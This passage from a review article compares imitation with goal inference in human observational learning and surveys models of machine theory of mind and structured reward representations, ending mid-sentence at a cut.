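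Participants knew whom to ignore, although they never saw the other player's results. Najar and colleagues suggest that learners trust a player who tends to choose what the learners already think is best. Adding this rule improved the model's fit in both of their own experiments. Learners can use the rule without reasoning about the other player's mind, but it would lead those with mistaken views to trust others who share them.

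Goal inference had little chance to be useful in this task. Participants knew that each symbol was worth the same to both players, so learning what the other player preferred was the same as learning what to choose. They could also learn from their own wins and losses. Najar and colleagues accept that people may infer goals when they have only demonstrations to learn from, or when an experimenter asks them to predict what someone will do.

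### Simulated learners with an expert's map

In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) used simulations to argue that copying can help a learner find out how the world works as well as what to choose. A learner needs both in tasks with many steps, where copying would otherwise look less useful.

Their learners searched a 10-by-10 grid with walls and four possible reward sites. For the first ten attempts an expert that already knew the grid searched alongside them, and for the next ten they were alone. Decision biasing became a mixture of two policies:

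π = (1 − ω) π_own + ω π_social

Here π_social always takes the step that brings the learner closest to the expert, and ω is the weight the learner gives it. Value shaping added a fixed bonus κ to the value of whatever the expert did in each square:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + κ

Some learners only updated the values of their actions. Others also learned where each action led, and used that knowledge to simulate actions between real ones.

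Value shapers performed as well as the expert both while it was present and after it left. Among learners that followed the expert without building a map, performance collapsed once they were alone, falling below that of learners that had never had an expert. Learners that followed the expert and built a map kept improving and overtook the value shapers. When Keßler and colleagues swapped two of the rewards, all the learners with maps recovered.

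The learners with maps also ended up with values and maps closer to the expert's than those of similar learners that had searched alone, especially near the rewards. Copying took them to useful parts of the grid, where they learned from their own experience without inferring anything about the expert.

Because these are simulations, they show only that copying can produce this resemblance, not whether people learn this way. They weaken one argument for goal inference, since two people can end up with similar values and similar knowledge of a place without either working out what the other was thinking. Keßler and colleagues did not include a learner that used IRL, so they could not say how much better or worse it would have done. Their simulated expert also had the same rewards as the learners.

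### Learning from someone with different tastes

Collette and colleagues separated what the agent wanted from what the observer wanted. Forty-three people in a brain scanner watched two agents play three slot machines, each of which gave out the same three foods with different probabilities. Participants had already learned that one agent liked roughly the same foods as they did and that the other had very different tastes. They never saw which food came out. They sometimes had to choose a machine themselves, and at the end they received a food from one of those choices.

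Someone who copied the agent with different tastes would get food they disliked. Collette and colleagues therefore gave their imitation model an extra parameter that let it do the opposite of what the agent did. The other model inferred which foods each machine contained, then valued the machines by the participant's own tastes. Collette and colleagues call this inverse RL, although the observer already knows the agent's preferences and infers facts about the machines. People inferred the positions of the food carts in much the same way in Baker and colleagues' experiment.

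The two strategies differ most in how they rate the middle machine. Suppose the agent likes chocolate, nuts and raisins in that order, with equal gaps between them. The participant likes raisins best, likes nuts almost as much and can't stand chocolate. A participant who does the opposite of the agent will swap the best and worst machines but still rate the nut machine halfway between them. A participant who has worked out that it contains nuts will rate it nearly as highly as the best one.

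The inference model fitted almost every participant better, and its advantage was clearest for the middle machine. If people had relied only on reversal, they would have chosen that machine equally often after watching either agent, but they chose it less often after watching the agent with different tastes. However, Collette and colleagues acknowledge that the model's parameters for updating beliefs can also capture differences in how much people like each food. Some of the model's better fit may therefore come from describing people's tastes more flexibly.

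The brain data provide separate evidence. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region associated with thinking about other minds, increased with a machine's value to the agent, and did so for both agents. If observers had been valuing the machines by their own tastes, activity should have fallen as the value to the agent with opposite tastes rose. People with a stronger signal also learned more successfully from that agent. The correlation was modest, at 0.39, and cannot show that the activity caused the better choices.

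### Mixing the two strategies

People may use both strategies and switch between them. Charpentier, Iigaya and O'Doherty designed a task in which imitation and emulation often call for different choices. They described it in *Neuro-computational account of arbitration between imitation and emulation during human observational learning* (2019) and published the final version as *A Neuro-computational Account of Arbitration between Choice Imitation and Goal Emulation* (2020).

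Participants saw three slot machines that gave out green, blue and red tokens. Only one colour was valuable at any time, and it changed without warning. Participants did not know which colour it was, but the agent they watched did. The machines displayed their proportions of each colour, and on every turn one machine was out of use. Suppose the proportions were as follows:

| | Green | Blue | Red |
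|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Left machine | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Middle machine | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| Right machine | 20% | 5% | 75% |

The agent has been choosing the middle machine, which suggests that blue tokens are valuable. It then chooses the left machine over the middle one, which makes sense only if green tokens are now valuable. The left machine is unavailable on the participant's turn. An imitator will probably choose the middle machine, because the agent has chosen it most often. An emulator will choose the right machine, which has more green tokens, even though the agent has not chosen it.

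In a first group of 30 people, both the agent's past actions and the inferred colour helped to predict choices. The best of nine models mixed imitation and emulation, and gave more weight to emulation when its predictions were more reliable. When Charpentier and colleagues simulated choices with the models, only the mixture reproduced both effects. The pure emulation model did not tend to repeat the agent's actions, and the pure imitation model did not respond to colour. They registered their analysis in advance, repeated the study with 30 more people and got the same results. The reliability of emulation correlated with activity in several brain regions, including the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier work had linked to switching between habits and planning.

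The task hid the value of the agent's winnings, so participants could not learn from another person's rewards. Some papers, including *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, also call that kind of learning emulation, so studies on this subject can appear to contradict each other.

People showed a similar mixture when predicting an opponent. In *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, Wise, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) had 150 people collect coins in a virtual world while avoiding a "blob monster". The monster headed for trees, red ground or the participant's own robot, and kept the same preference as the landscape changed from game to game. Before each of the monster's turns, participants predicted where it would go.

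One set of models learned the monster's policy by assuming it would tend to repeat past moves. Another calculated the best route to what the monster wanted. The goal-based model fitted people's predictions much better than policy learning alone, and a mixture that gave 87 per cent of the weight to goals fitted best, though Wise and colleagues had not planned to test it. They also gave the goal-based model the monster's true preferences, so the comparison shows that people predicted moves from goals but not how they discovered those goals.

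To study the discovery itself, they asked participants to rate the monster's preferences. Nearly everyone did better than chance. A model that tested hypotheses about the preferences matched the ratings better than maximum entropy IRL, which assumes that features of the landscape stay fixed and so could not account for a robot that moved. But even this model explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in ratings. The evidence that people inferred the goal is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how they did it.

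### Learning whether to copy

Copying has so far appeared as a fixed tendency that a learner turns up or down. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, argue that people learn from experience whether to copy at all. In their model, what others do is one more feature of an option, like its colour:

Q(option) = s_colour × w_colour + s_others × w_others

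Here s_others is the share of other people who chose the option, and w_others is the weight the learner gives to that share. The weight rises if following the majority brings rewards, but it can become negative if following the majority brings losses, and the learner then starts to avoid what others choose.

They tested this in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, the majority chose the better of two colours for some participants and the worse one for others. Everyone then chose between two new colours. On the first choice, 92 per cent of those who had seen a helpful majority followed the majority, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen a misleading one. The effect also carried over to a different task, in which people estimated the number of items on a screen and could revise their answer after seeing someone else's. Participants who had learned to trust the majority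 moved further towards the other person's estimate.

This directly challenges value shaping, which treats another person's choice as a small reward. The new model fitted the data better than both value shaping and fixed copying rules in every experiment. Another result suggests that people learn about colours and about other people in the same way. When a colour and the majority both predicted a reward, participants learned less about the colour than when it was the only clue, as also happens when two ordinary clues predict the same reward.

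We can learn less about goal inference from these results, because participants saw how many others chose each colour, or how much those people earned, but could not work out any individual's preferences. Schultner and colleagues also did not test a model that inferred goals. Their account explains how someone could learn that following the crowd brings rewards, but it would have trouble explaining how someone could tell from a stranger's first few steps that he is going somewhere else.

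### When to stop watching

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of situation in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*. Participants had to reach a treasure chest, often behind a barrier that opened only with an amulet. Only one of several wizards on the map had the right amulet. Participants could search for themselves, spending 3 points a step and 5 for each wizard, or spend 1 point to watch another character take a step. That character usually knew where the amulet was but might be after a different chest.

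Ying and colleagues propose that people compare the cost of searching now with the expected cost of watching first:

Cost of watching = Σ pᵢ (c × Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about what the character wants and believes, and pᵢ is its probability. Tᵢ is the number of steps the observer would need to watch if the hypothesis were true, c is the effort of watching one step, and Cᵢ is the effort of the search that would remain.

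Suppose the observer would lose 40 points by searching now. If the character needs the same amulet, the observer can identify the right wizard by watching for five steps and then lose 25 points searching, for a total loss of 30. If the character is going elsewhere, the observer will realise this after three steps and still lose 40 points searching, for a total of 43. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the character needs the amulet, the average loss from watching first is 35.2 points, so watching is worthwhile. If the chance is 20 per cent, the average loss is 40.4 points, so the observer should start searching.

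Across four experiments with 298 people, this model closely matched how long participants watched. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89, while versions without the goal inference or the comparison of costs scored no more than 0.21. Ying and colleagues fixed all the model's parameters in advance, which makes the match more impressive.

In the last experiment, participants could watch either an expert or a novice who was also searching for the amulet. When the map had few wizards and the novice stood next to one, they watched the novice, because its next moves would show whether that wizard had the amulet. They switched to the expert when the map had many wizards, because ruling out one was less useful. A rule such as "copy the most skilled" does not predict this switch.

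People watched somewhat more than the model predicted. They may have been curious, or, as *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* suggests, they may have wanted to see another step or two in case the last one was a mistake. The study is weaker in its comparisons, because it tested the model only against reduced versions of itself. Ying and colleagues criticise accounts like Schultner and colleagues' for ignoring goals, but did not test one on their maps.

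### Children who copy selectively, and children who copy everything

Infants sometimes reproduce a result without copying the action. In an experiment that Gergely, Bekkering and Király published in 2002, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while using her hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders. A week later, 69 per cent of the infants who had seen her hands free touched the light with their own heads, compared with 21 per cent of those who had seen her holding the blanket.

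Gergely and his colleagues called this rational imitation. If the adult's hands were free and she still used her head, she presumably had a reason, so using the head was worth copying. If her hands were occupied, she used her head only as a substitute, and an infant with free hands could use them instead. In inverse planning terms, the blanket explains the odd action because it made the usual one harder.

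Later experiments produced simpler explanations. Paulus and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the adult with free hands had rested them on the table, a posture infants can match while leaning forward. In their study of 95 infants, copying depended more on how well the infants could match the adult's movements than on whether the action was efficient. Beisert and colleagues suggested in 2012 that the blanket had distracted the infants. When they changed how noticeable it was, the results reversed. The original difference is therefore weak evidence that infants judge whether an action was sensible.

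Experiments with failed attempts provide better evidence. *The direct perception hypothesis* cites research in which 18-month-olds watched someone try and fail to do something, then completed the action themselves. The children had never seen the completed action, so they could not have copied it, although they may have worked out what to do from the objects alone.

Slightly older children who are shown how to get a prize out of a puzzle box often copy even the steps that do nothing to open it. Psychologists call this overimitation. According to Rizvanović and colleagues, overimitation emerges between 18 months and 3 years and increases into adulthood.

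One explanation is that children want to be like the person they are copying. Rizvanović and colleagues describe a study in which 4- and 5-year-olds saw one adult open a box efficiently and another open it inefficiently. The children were more likely to use the inefficient method if the adult who had shown it was in the room. When they were alone, they tended to use the efficient one. Another explanation is that children see the useless steps as a rule about how people do things. In support of this, 3- to 6-year-olds copied such steps more often when the adult described them as a convention than when she described them as a way to get something done.

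Najar and colleagues mention a third explanation, that a demonstration changes what children believe about how the object works, so that the useless step seems necessary. This could explain why a child who has never seen the box opened any other way copies the step, but not why children who know the efficient method abandon it when a particular adult is watching.

Rizvanović and colleagues then tested whether children copy useless steps more when two people perform them together, as they might if they take joint action as a sign of a social convention. The 101 children, aged 3 to 6, copied at similar rates whether one person or two had shown them the box, and it made little difference whether the two coordinated. Children therefore overimitate joint actions too, but the study did not support the idea that acting together makes a step look more like a convention.

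Overimitation can involve reasoning about goals, even though it at first seems to be the best evidence that people copy without thinking about them. A child who copies to please an adult or to follow a convention has concluded that how an action is done matters as well as its result. An inverse planner could represent this by rewarding the steps themselves. Adults can also help children reach this conclusion by demonstrating in a way that marks which steps to copy.

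Researchers often contrast children who overimitate with chimpanzees, which tend to pursue the result and ignore useless steps. Sauciuc and Persson (2023), in *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, warn that such comparisons rely too heavily on children from Western societies.

### Conditions that favour each strategy

The studies of adults conflict less than they seem to, because they gave participants different reasons to infer goals.

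| Study | Did the agent want what the participant wanted? | What participants could learn from besides the agent's actions | Best-fitting account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najar and colleagues | Yes | Their own wins and losses | Value shaping |
| Charpentier and colleagues | Yes, but the valuable colour kept changing | Colours shown on the machines | A mixture |
| Collette and colleagues | One agent did and one did not | The agents' known tastes | Inferring what the machines contained |
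| Wise and colleagues | No | The layout of the landscape | Mostly goals, with some policy learning |

Copying did best when the participant and the agent shared a goal that didn't change and participants could check the results themselves. Goal inference did better when their tastes differed, or when the surroundings changed but the goal didn't. But the studies differed in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied all these conditions in one experiment.

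Goal inference should also have an advantage when the options change. Collette and colleagues point out that an imitator's values depend on the alternatives the agent had. A poor slot machine looks good to an imitator if the agent only ever chose between it and a worse one. Someone who has worked out what each machine contains can compare the poor machine with one from a different room. Inference is less useful when the agent's goal is hard to identify. Charpentier and colleagues made the goal harder to identify by giving the machines more even mixtures of colours, which they expected to push people towards imitation. They expected frequent changes in the agent's actions to push people towards inference.

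People also use different strategies in the same task. Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, studied how people balance watching others against their own experience. A substantial proportion of participants switched between the two sources according to which was making smaller errors, but others used different strategies. A group can therefore look as if it mixes copying and inference when many of its members use only one. In the study with the monster, the mixture fitted the group best, but goal inference alone was the best model for the largest number of individuals.

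## Observers that learn without a built-in planner

An observer that only copies past behavior has little basis for predicting what an agent will do in a place where nobody has watched it act. An observer that inverts a planner can still make a prediction there, but only because a researcher has built in the assumption that agents choose sensibly. Some researchers think an observer could instead learn what to expect of agents by watching enough of them.

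Most of the evidence so far concerns how accurately such observers predict. Their accuracy doesn't establish whether they make the same mistakes as people or could learn from the experience a child has.

### A network that watches strangers

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a neural network called ToMnet to observe simulated agents moving around mazes of 11 by 11 squares, with randomly placed walls and four coloured objects. In the experiments on goals, each agent strongly preferred one object, received a small penalty for every move and planned the best route.

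Each training example gave the network a record of what one agent had done in earlier mazes, then showed it the same agent in a new maze. The network had to predict what the agent would do next. Because the examples covered many agents, it could not succeed by memorising one agent's habits, and had to learn how to size up a stranger from a few observations. Researchers call this meta-learning. The full network has three parts:

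1. The character network turns each past episode into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. The total summarises what the agent is like.
2. The mental-state network combines this summary with the agent's moves so far in the current maze, and produces a second summary of the agent's present state of mind.
3. The prediction network takes both summaries and the current maze. It gives a probability for each possible next action and for each object the agent might take, along with a map of the squares the agent is likely to visit.

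Training adjusts all three parts so that the network assigns a higher probability to what the agent actually did. The training data don't specify what the network's summaries should mean, and they don't include the agents' rewards.

A simple test shows how training can replace an explicit prior. Rabinowitz and colleagues created agents that chose at random among five actions, with fixed probabilities that differed from agent to agent. In one population, most agents strongly favoured one action, and in another, their choices were much more erratic. By Bayes' rule, seeing an agent go left once should raise the probability that it will go left next time from 20 per cent to 96 per cent in the first population, but only to 25 per cent in the second. Networks trained on such populations came close to the Bayesian answers, although nobody had programmed Bayes' rule into them.

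The network also learned to weigh effort against reward. Rabinowitz and colleagues heavily penalized movement for a fifth of the goal-seeking agents, which then usually took the nearest object. If an agent had made a long detour to an orange object, the network predicted that it would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, the network mostly predicted that it would take the closest object next time.

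The network had no planner, but it learned from agents that had one. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can learn the regularities of rational choice from agents that choose rationally. It does not show whether an observer could also learn them from the much messier behaviour of real people.

### False beliefs on a grid

In later experiments, the agents were themselves neural networks, and most could see only part of the maze. ToMnet typically assigned a probability of 48 per cent to the action taken by an agent it had not seen before, compared with 33 per cent for a version without either summary.

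Rabinowitz and colleagues then adapted the Sally-Anne test. In the original, a child watches someone put an object away and leave, then sees the object moved. The child has to say where the person will look for it. In the grid version, an agent saw its favourite object, then walked away to a star it had to visit first. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. An agent that could see only two squares in each direction would miss a swap further away and head back to the old location.

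ToMnet received the whole maze as input, but it correctly predicted that the agent would turn back if the swap had happened out of the agent's sight. Its predictions were much the same when its training had included no swaps. The predictions were less sharp than the agents' real behaviour, because ToMnet predicted that distant changes would affect the agents slightly.

This result was impressive in 2018, but it has a simpler possible explanation than a grasp of false beliefs. The network may have learned that distant objects have little effect on an agent's next step. To make the network report beliefs explicitly, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train the agents to state where they thought each object was, then use those statements as the correct answers when training the network. They acknowledge that people rarely supply such information so freely. They also left comparison with human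 judgements to future work.

### Giving beliefs and desires their own place

ToMnet's summaries are hard to interpret because no particular number in them has to represent a belief or a desire. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that represents beliefs and desires separately. The network observes simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend class. Each pedestrian has stable preferences and may wrongly believe that some destinations are closed.

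The network estimates a pedestrian's desires from ten past walks. It estimates beliefs by comparing those walks with five recent ones, since someone who stops visiting a favourite café may think it has closed. The part that predicts the destination receives only these two estimates and the current path, so a researcher can change either estimate and see how the prediction changes.

Doering and colleagues compared it with a network that had the same training but no such restriction, and with a Bayesian inverse planner. These are the percentages of correct predictions for unfamiliar pedestrians with new combinations of false beliefs:

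| | Half the path seen | Whole path seen |
|---|:-:|:-:|
| Separate beliefs and desires | 38% | 56% |
| Same training, no restriction | 29% | 45% |
| Bayesian inverse planner | 40% | 94% |

The planner had an advantage because its formula closely matched the way the simulator generated routes. The structured network, which had no such formula built in, was correct 17 per cent of the time after a quarter of the path, compared with 30 per cent for the planner, but it was nearly as accurate by the halfway point.

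The network's predictions depended much less on beliefs. In the simulation, pedestrians never walk to a place they think is closed. Yet when Doering and colleagues changed the network's estimate so that the pedestrian believed the true destination was closed, the predicted probability of going there fell by only about 2 percentage points on average. The effect was small partly because the half-finished path already pointed to that destination. But removing the belief component also changed the network's accuracy by less than one point. A network can evidently predict destinations fairly well while making little use of beliefs, even though they help cause the behaviour.

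### Thirty-two million examples

Jara-Ettinger argued in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019) that networks of this kind need far too much data to be a realistic account of how people learn. He estimated that the best of them needed 32 million examples to infer goals as well as a six-month-old. An infant learning this way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day, or about two a second without sleep.

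The figure matches ToMnet's training, which used 2 million batches of 16 examples, but the network may have needed fewer. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose sensible-looking settings without trying to optimise them, and did not report how well the network would have done with fewer examples.

The infant's task is also easier than the word "labelled" suggests. In the experiments on goals, the labels were what the agent did next, which an infant can see by continuing to watch. Only the experiment on explicit beliefs needed someone to supply the agents' beliefs as labels.

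The comparison also assumes that the infant and the network start from the same point and learn the same thing. ToMnet began with random settings and had to learn that walls block movement, whereas an infant may be born with some relevant expectations. But ToMnet received a map with each kind of object already marked, while an infant has to pick out people and objects from a changing scene. ToMnet also learned to handle mazes and hidden swaps, which are not part of the usual tests for six-month-olds.

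Doering and colleagues' network learned from only 2,040 walks, although it went through them 300 times and was given the correct beliefs and desires as labels. Some built-in structure and more informative labels can therefore greatly reduce the number of distinct examples needed, at least in a small simulated world. Jara-Ettinger's figure is a poor estimate of what learning requires, but his broader objection still has force. Three-month-olds appear to expect efficient reaching before they can reach for objects themselves, and nobody has shown that a network could learn to expect this from three months of an infant's experience.

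### The same test for infants and machines

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues introduced in 2021, allows a more direct comparison. Its short animations are modelled on infant experiments. In the first few, an agent behaves consistently, for example by always approaching the same one of two objects. The final animation has an expected and an unexpected version, and a model passes if its surprise score is higher for the unexpected one.

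Gala Stojnić and colleagues reported in 2023 that 11-month-olds expected agents to pursue particular objects, not places, and to move efficiently. The neural networks they tested, which had learned from a separate set of animations, failed to capture what the infants knew. By contrast, a Bayesian model that Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues published in 2022 got nearly perfect scores on most of the tasks. The model had built-in assumptions about goals and planning, and learned each agent's preferences and efficiency from the first few animations.

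This is good evidence that assumptions about goals and efficiency make these tasks much easier. It does not show that infants are born with these assumptions, since a network with different training might acquire them. The Bayesian model's nearly perfect score also does not show that it is a good match for infants, because the benchmark scores models against the answers its designers considered correct.

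### A language model proposes and Bayes' rule decides

Jara-Ettinger proposed combining the two approaches. A network would quickly generate guesses about what an agent might think or want, and a planner would then check them. Researchers have since built such hybrids with language models, which can generate hypotheses about situations that nobody has described in advance.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates almost the whole process. Given a story and a question, a language model identifies the events and selects the relevant mental states. It proposes a few possibilities for each state and estimates conditional probabilities, such as the probability of an action given a belief and a goal. The program combines these estimates by Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, the program adds another mental state or an earlier event and tries again, with a small penalty for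 each addition.

In one AutoToM example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. The program's first model includes what happened to the roses, what Kavya saw and what she believes, and it gives a 50 per cent chance that she thinks they are fresh. Since this is no better than a guess, the program adds her action and her goal to the model. Arranging the roses for a customer makes sense if she thinks they are fresh, so her action is evidence of what she believes.

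In the first version of the study, AutoToM used the language model GPT-4o and averaged 81 per cent on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, compared with 63 per cent when GPT-4o answered directly. The gain was largest on questions about long descriptions of someone searching an apartment, where accuracy rose from 44 to 76 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that the published version also outperforms large reasoning models. GPT-4o is now well behind the best models, so current models may not show gains of the same size.

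In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested a similar method, LAIP, on a version of the food-truck problem. An agent walks past an open Chinese restaurant, finds that the Japanese one is closed, and returns to the Chinese one. GPT-4o suggested 20 hypotheses about the agent's tastes. It gave the correct ranking of Japanese, Chinese and Mexican food a probability of 48 per cent when it estimated how likely each action was under each hypothesis and combined the results step by step, and 1 per cent when it judged the hypotheses directly.

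Both methods are called inverse planning, but they use a language model instead of a planner like the one in the nine-square room. The model learned from text to estimate what someone with a given belief and goal would do. Bayes' rule is built in, but the expectation that people act sensibly comes from training.

The objection about training data therefore applies to these hybrids too. A language model trains on far more text than any child hears, much of it explaining why people did things. A hybrid might describe how an adult reasons about a stranger, but it does not explain how a child learns to do this.

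### People as routines

Language models can also suggest explanations that do not mention goals. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, argue that much everyday behaviour follows a script. To predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing, an observer only needs to know the routine "wait for the green light, then go", not where the pedestrian is headed.

If someone paces up and down the middle column of the nine-square room, every step is equally good or bad for reaching the door and the window. An observer who considers only those two goals will always consider them equally likely, but one who considers the routine "go up to the wall, then down to the wall" can soon predict every step.

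Jha and colleagues' method, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the observed actions. It then weighs them by Bayes' rule, as in the nine-square room but with programs in place of goals. Each program specifies one action in each situation, and the method allows a small probability that the agent does something else. If there are six possible actions and that probability is 10 per cent, the specified action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. One step that fits one program but not another therefore favours the first by 45 to 1.

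To test ROTE on people, Jha and colleagues asked 10 participants to act out 10 routines in a grid world with coloured blocks. Another 25 people watched 20 steps of such behaviour and predicted the next 5. ROTE predicted the participants' actions about as accurately as these observers did, and better than behaviour cloning, a language model answering directly, or AutoToM. In simpler tests with scripted agents, its programs also transferred to new surroundings better than the other methods did, though they lost some accuracy.

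These results are weaker evidence against goal-based models than they appear. The researchers had asked the participants to follow routines, which favours a method that looks for routines. Jha and colleagues also ran AutoToM with much smaller language models than the one Zhang and colleagues had used. And a program can contain a goal. Some of the scripted agents, for instance, used a route-planner to find all the green blocks. Programs can also describe what an agent wants instead of what it does.

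ROTE did best against its rivals in a household simulator, where it predicted which tool a robot controlled by a language model would use next. But forcing its programs into a strict sequence of states made their predictions there significantly worse. Jha and colleagues suggest that traditional inverse planning may suit such situations better. Their results support using routines to predict habitual behaviour, but do not show that observers can manage without inferring goals.

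### Equal scores and different mistakes

ROTE matched people's overall accuracy, but ROTE and people differed in which behaviors they predicted well. ROTE predicted routines such as "move up if possible, otherwise down" better than people did. People were much better at predicting someone patrolling clockwise or moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues say it remains to be tested whether ROTE's programs resemble the way people think about others.

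Gelpí and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. They tested LAIP on questions about the goals of someone searching an apartment, which vary in what that person believes or does. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| What the question involves | People | LAIP with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| A true belief | 86 | 78 | 48 |
| A false belief | 77 | 47 | 43 |
| A belief that has been updated | 65 | 80 | 3 |
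| Future actions | 68 | 64 | 43 |
| All questions | 74 | 68 | 34 |

LAIP scored within 7 points of people overall, but it was 30 points worse than people on questions about false beliefs and 15 points better on questions about updated beliefs, which people found hardest. It is a much better predictor than GPT-4 alone, but it does a poor job of explaining why people find some of these questions harder than others.

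On the restaurant problem, LAIP's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. Gelpí and colleagues had no human answers to compare them with, but they argue that LAIP probably matches people closely because Baker and colleagues' Bayesian model had fitted human judgements on similar problems. The argument is reasonable but indirect. Baker and colleagues' model correlated at 0.91 with people's judgements about desires. Even if both correlations came from the same trials, the correlation between LAIP and people could be as low as 0.71.

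Comparing a model's confidence with people's is a better test of how closely it resembles them than counting correct answers, because two observers can choose the same answer with very different certainty. The published version of AutoToM includes such a comparison, and Zhang and colleagues describe AutoToM's confidence as human-like.

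## Structured desires or weights on features

An observer needs a way to represent a desire before it can infer one. In the nine-square room, the desire was one of two destinations. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, it was a set of weights on 15 features of the traffic. Ho and Griffiths observe that models of people usually give agents highly structured mental contents, such as discrete objects, while engineers' models more often use weights on a list of continuous features.

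They attribute the difference to each field's aims. Cognitive scientists want to explain how people reach conclusions quickly from a few observations and extensive background knowledge. Engineers often have large collections of expert recordings and want to analyse them with little manual adjustment. A short list of goals suits the first purpose, while weights on features suit the second because nobody has to guess the possible goals in advance.

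However, a list of goals can be discrete without having much structure. "The door" and "the window", for example, have no parts that an observer could rearrange into a new desire. The strongest criticism of reward functions concerns this kind of structure, and it applies to many psychological models as well as to engineering.

### Coffee with sugar

Jara-Ettinger accepts that a number for each state of the world is useful for predicting an agent's next moves, but objects that we can't tell from these numbers where the rewards come from or what they would be in a new place. Someone who goes out for coffee may want both the drink and the company of friends, and may skip a better café because she has a meeting soon. A single high number for "being in the nearer café" combines these reasons, so we can't use it to predict what she would do on a day without meetings.

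He considers it a bigger problem that reward functions miss the logic and timing of desires. For example, a person might enjoy coffee only after eating, or mainly in the morning. They might like coffee and like milk, but not together, or they might like coffee with sugar, but neither alone.

The last case is easy to test against a weighted sum. Let one feature, with weight w₁, be 1 if the person has coffee and 0 if not. Define a second feature, with weight w₂, the same way for sugar. Suppose coffee with sugar is worth 1 to this person and every other combination is worth 0.

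| What the person has | Its value to them | Weighted sum | Weighted sum with a combined feature |
|---|:-:|:-:|:-:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee only | 0 | w₁ | w₁ |
| Sugar only | 0 | w₂ | w₂ |
| Coffee and sugar | 1 | w₁ + w₂ | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ |

In the third column, the second and third rows force both weights to be 0, but then coffee with sugar is also worth 0. More data can't help, because no pair of weights matches what this person wants. An observer who is limited to these two weights and has often seen the person take sweet coffee will conclude that they like coffee, sugar or both, and may then offer them a black coffee, which they don't want.

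The fourth column adds a feature that is 1 only when the person has both coffee and milk. Setting w₃ to 1 and the other weights to 0 now gives the right value in every row. The same feature works for the person who likes coffee and likes milk but not together, because weights of 1 for coffee, 1 for milk and −2 for the combination give milky coffee a value of 0.

But someone has to supply the combined feature. A set of n objects has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty combinations, which is 7 for three objects, 1,023 for 10 and more than a million for 20. An engineer who included them all could represent any desire about which objects go together. The engineer would give each object its own value, then give each pair any value not accounted for by its members' individual values, then do the same for each group of three, and so on.

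Reward functions can therefore represent logical desires, given enough features. The remaining dispute is about which possibilities an observer considers first and how well they carry over to new situations. After seeing someone choose coffee with sugar once, an observer who considers single objects first will expect the person to accept black coffee, while one who considers pairs first will expect them to want the sugar too. A weight on coffee with sugar gives no prediction about tea with honey, but an observer who thinks of the desire as "a hot drink and something sweet" can make one immediately. An engineer could add a feature for this broader category, but would have to think of it first.

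### Remembering what has happened

Desires about order cause a similar problem. Suppose someone in the nine-square room wants to visit the window and then leave by the door. In the top middle square, they should go right before visiting the window and left afterwards. A state that records only their position is the same both times, so no reward for being in particular squares can favour right the first time and left the second. Ho and Griffiths describe this as a general limitation of the usual reward function, which can express reaching a goal at low cost but not a condition such as going to the goal only after completing a subgoal.

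The remedy is to add the missing history to the state. If each state also records whether the person has visited the window, the room has 18 states instead of 9, and the door can have a reward that applies only after the visit. As with combined features, the numbers can grow quickly. Ten errands in any order need 1,024 settings of this memory, because each errand may or may not be done. If the order is fixed, the state only needs to record how many are done, which takes 11 settings.

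Engineers can write such desires compactly in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "eventually", "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. The person's desire becomes "eventually be at the window, and after that eventually be at the door". Engineers can also use a finite state machine, which is a set of stages with rules for moving between them. A reward machine is a finite state machine that also outputs rewards. For this errand, it would have one stage that ends at the window and a second that ends at the door, with a reward for completing the second. A planner can treat each pair of stage and square as a state, which gives the same 18 states as before.

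Ho and Griffiths report that cognitive scientists and computer scientists have recently used temporal logic, finite state machines and simple programs to describe what agents want. Roboticists were also interested in structured intentions some years earlier. *Inferring Human Intent from Video by Sampling Hierarchical Plans* (Holtzen, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that lets a robot infer a person's intent, represented as a hierarchy, from incomplete video. Ho and Griffiths point out that with all such methods, the more desires an observer can express, the harder it becomes to infer which one an agent has.

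### Desires joined by "and", "or" and "then"

Two years before his criticism appeared, Jara-Ettinger helped build a model of observers who infer structured desires. In *Interpreting actions by attributing compositional desires*, Velez-Ginorio, Siegel and colleagues (2017) combine simple goals, such as reaching a place, using "and", "or" and "then". The combinations can themselves be combined, so these three words are enough to build desires of any complexity.

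A desire of this kind often allows several plans. Someone who wants either coffee and milk or just tea, and then a scone, can get what they want in three ways:

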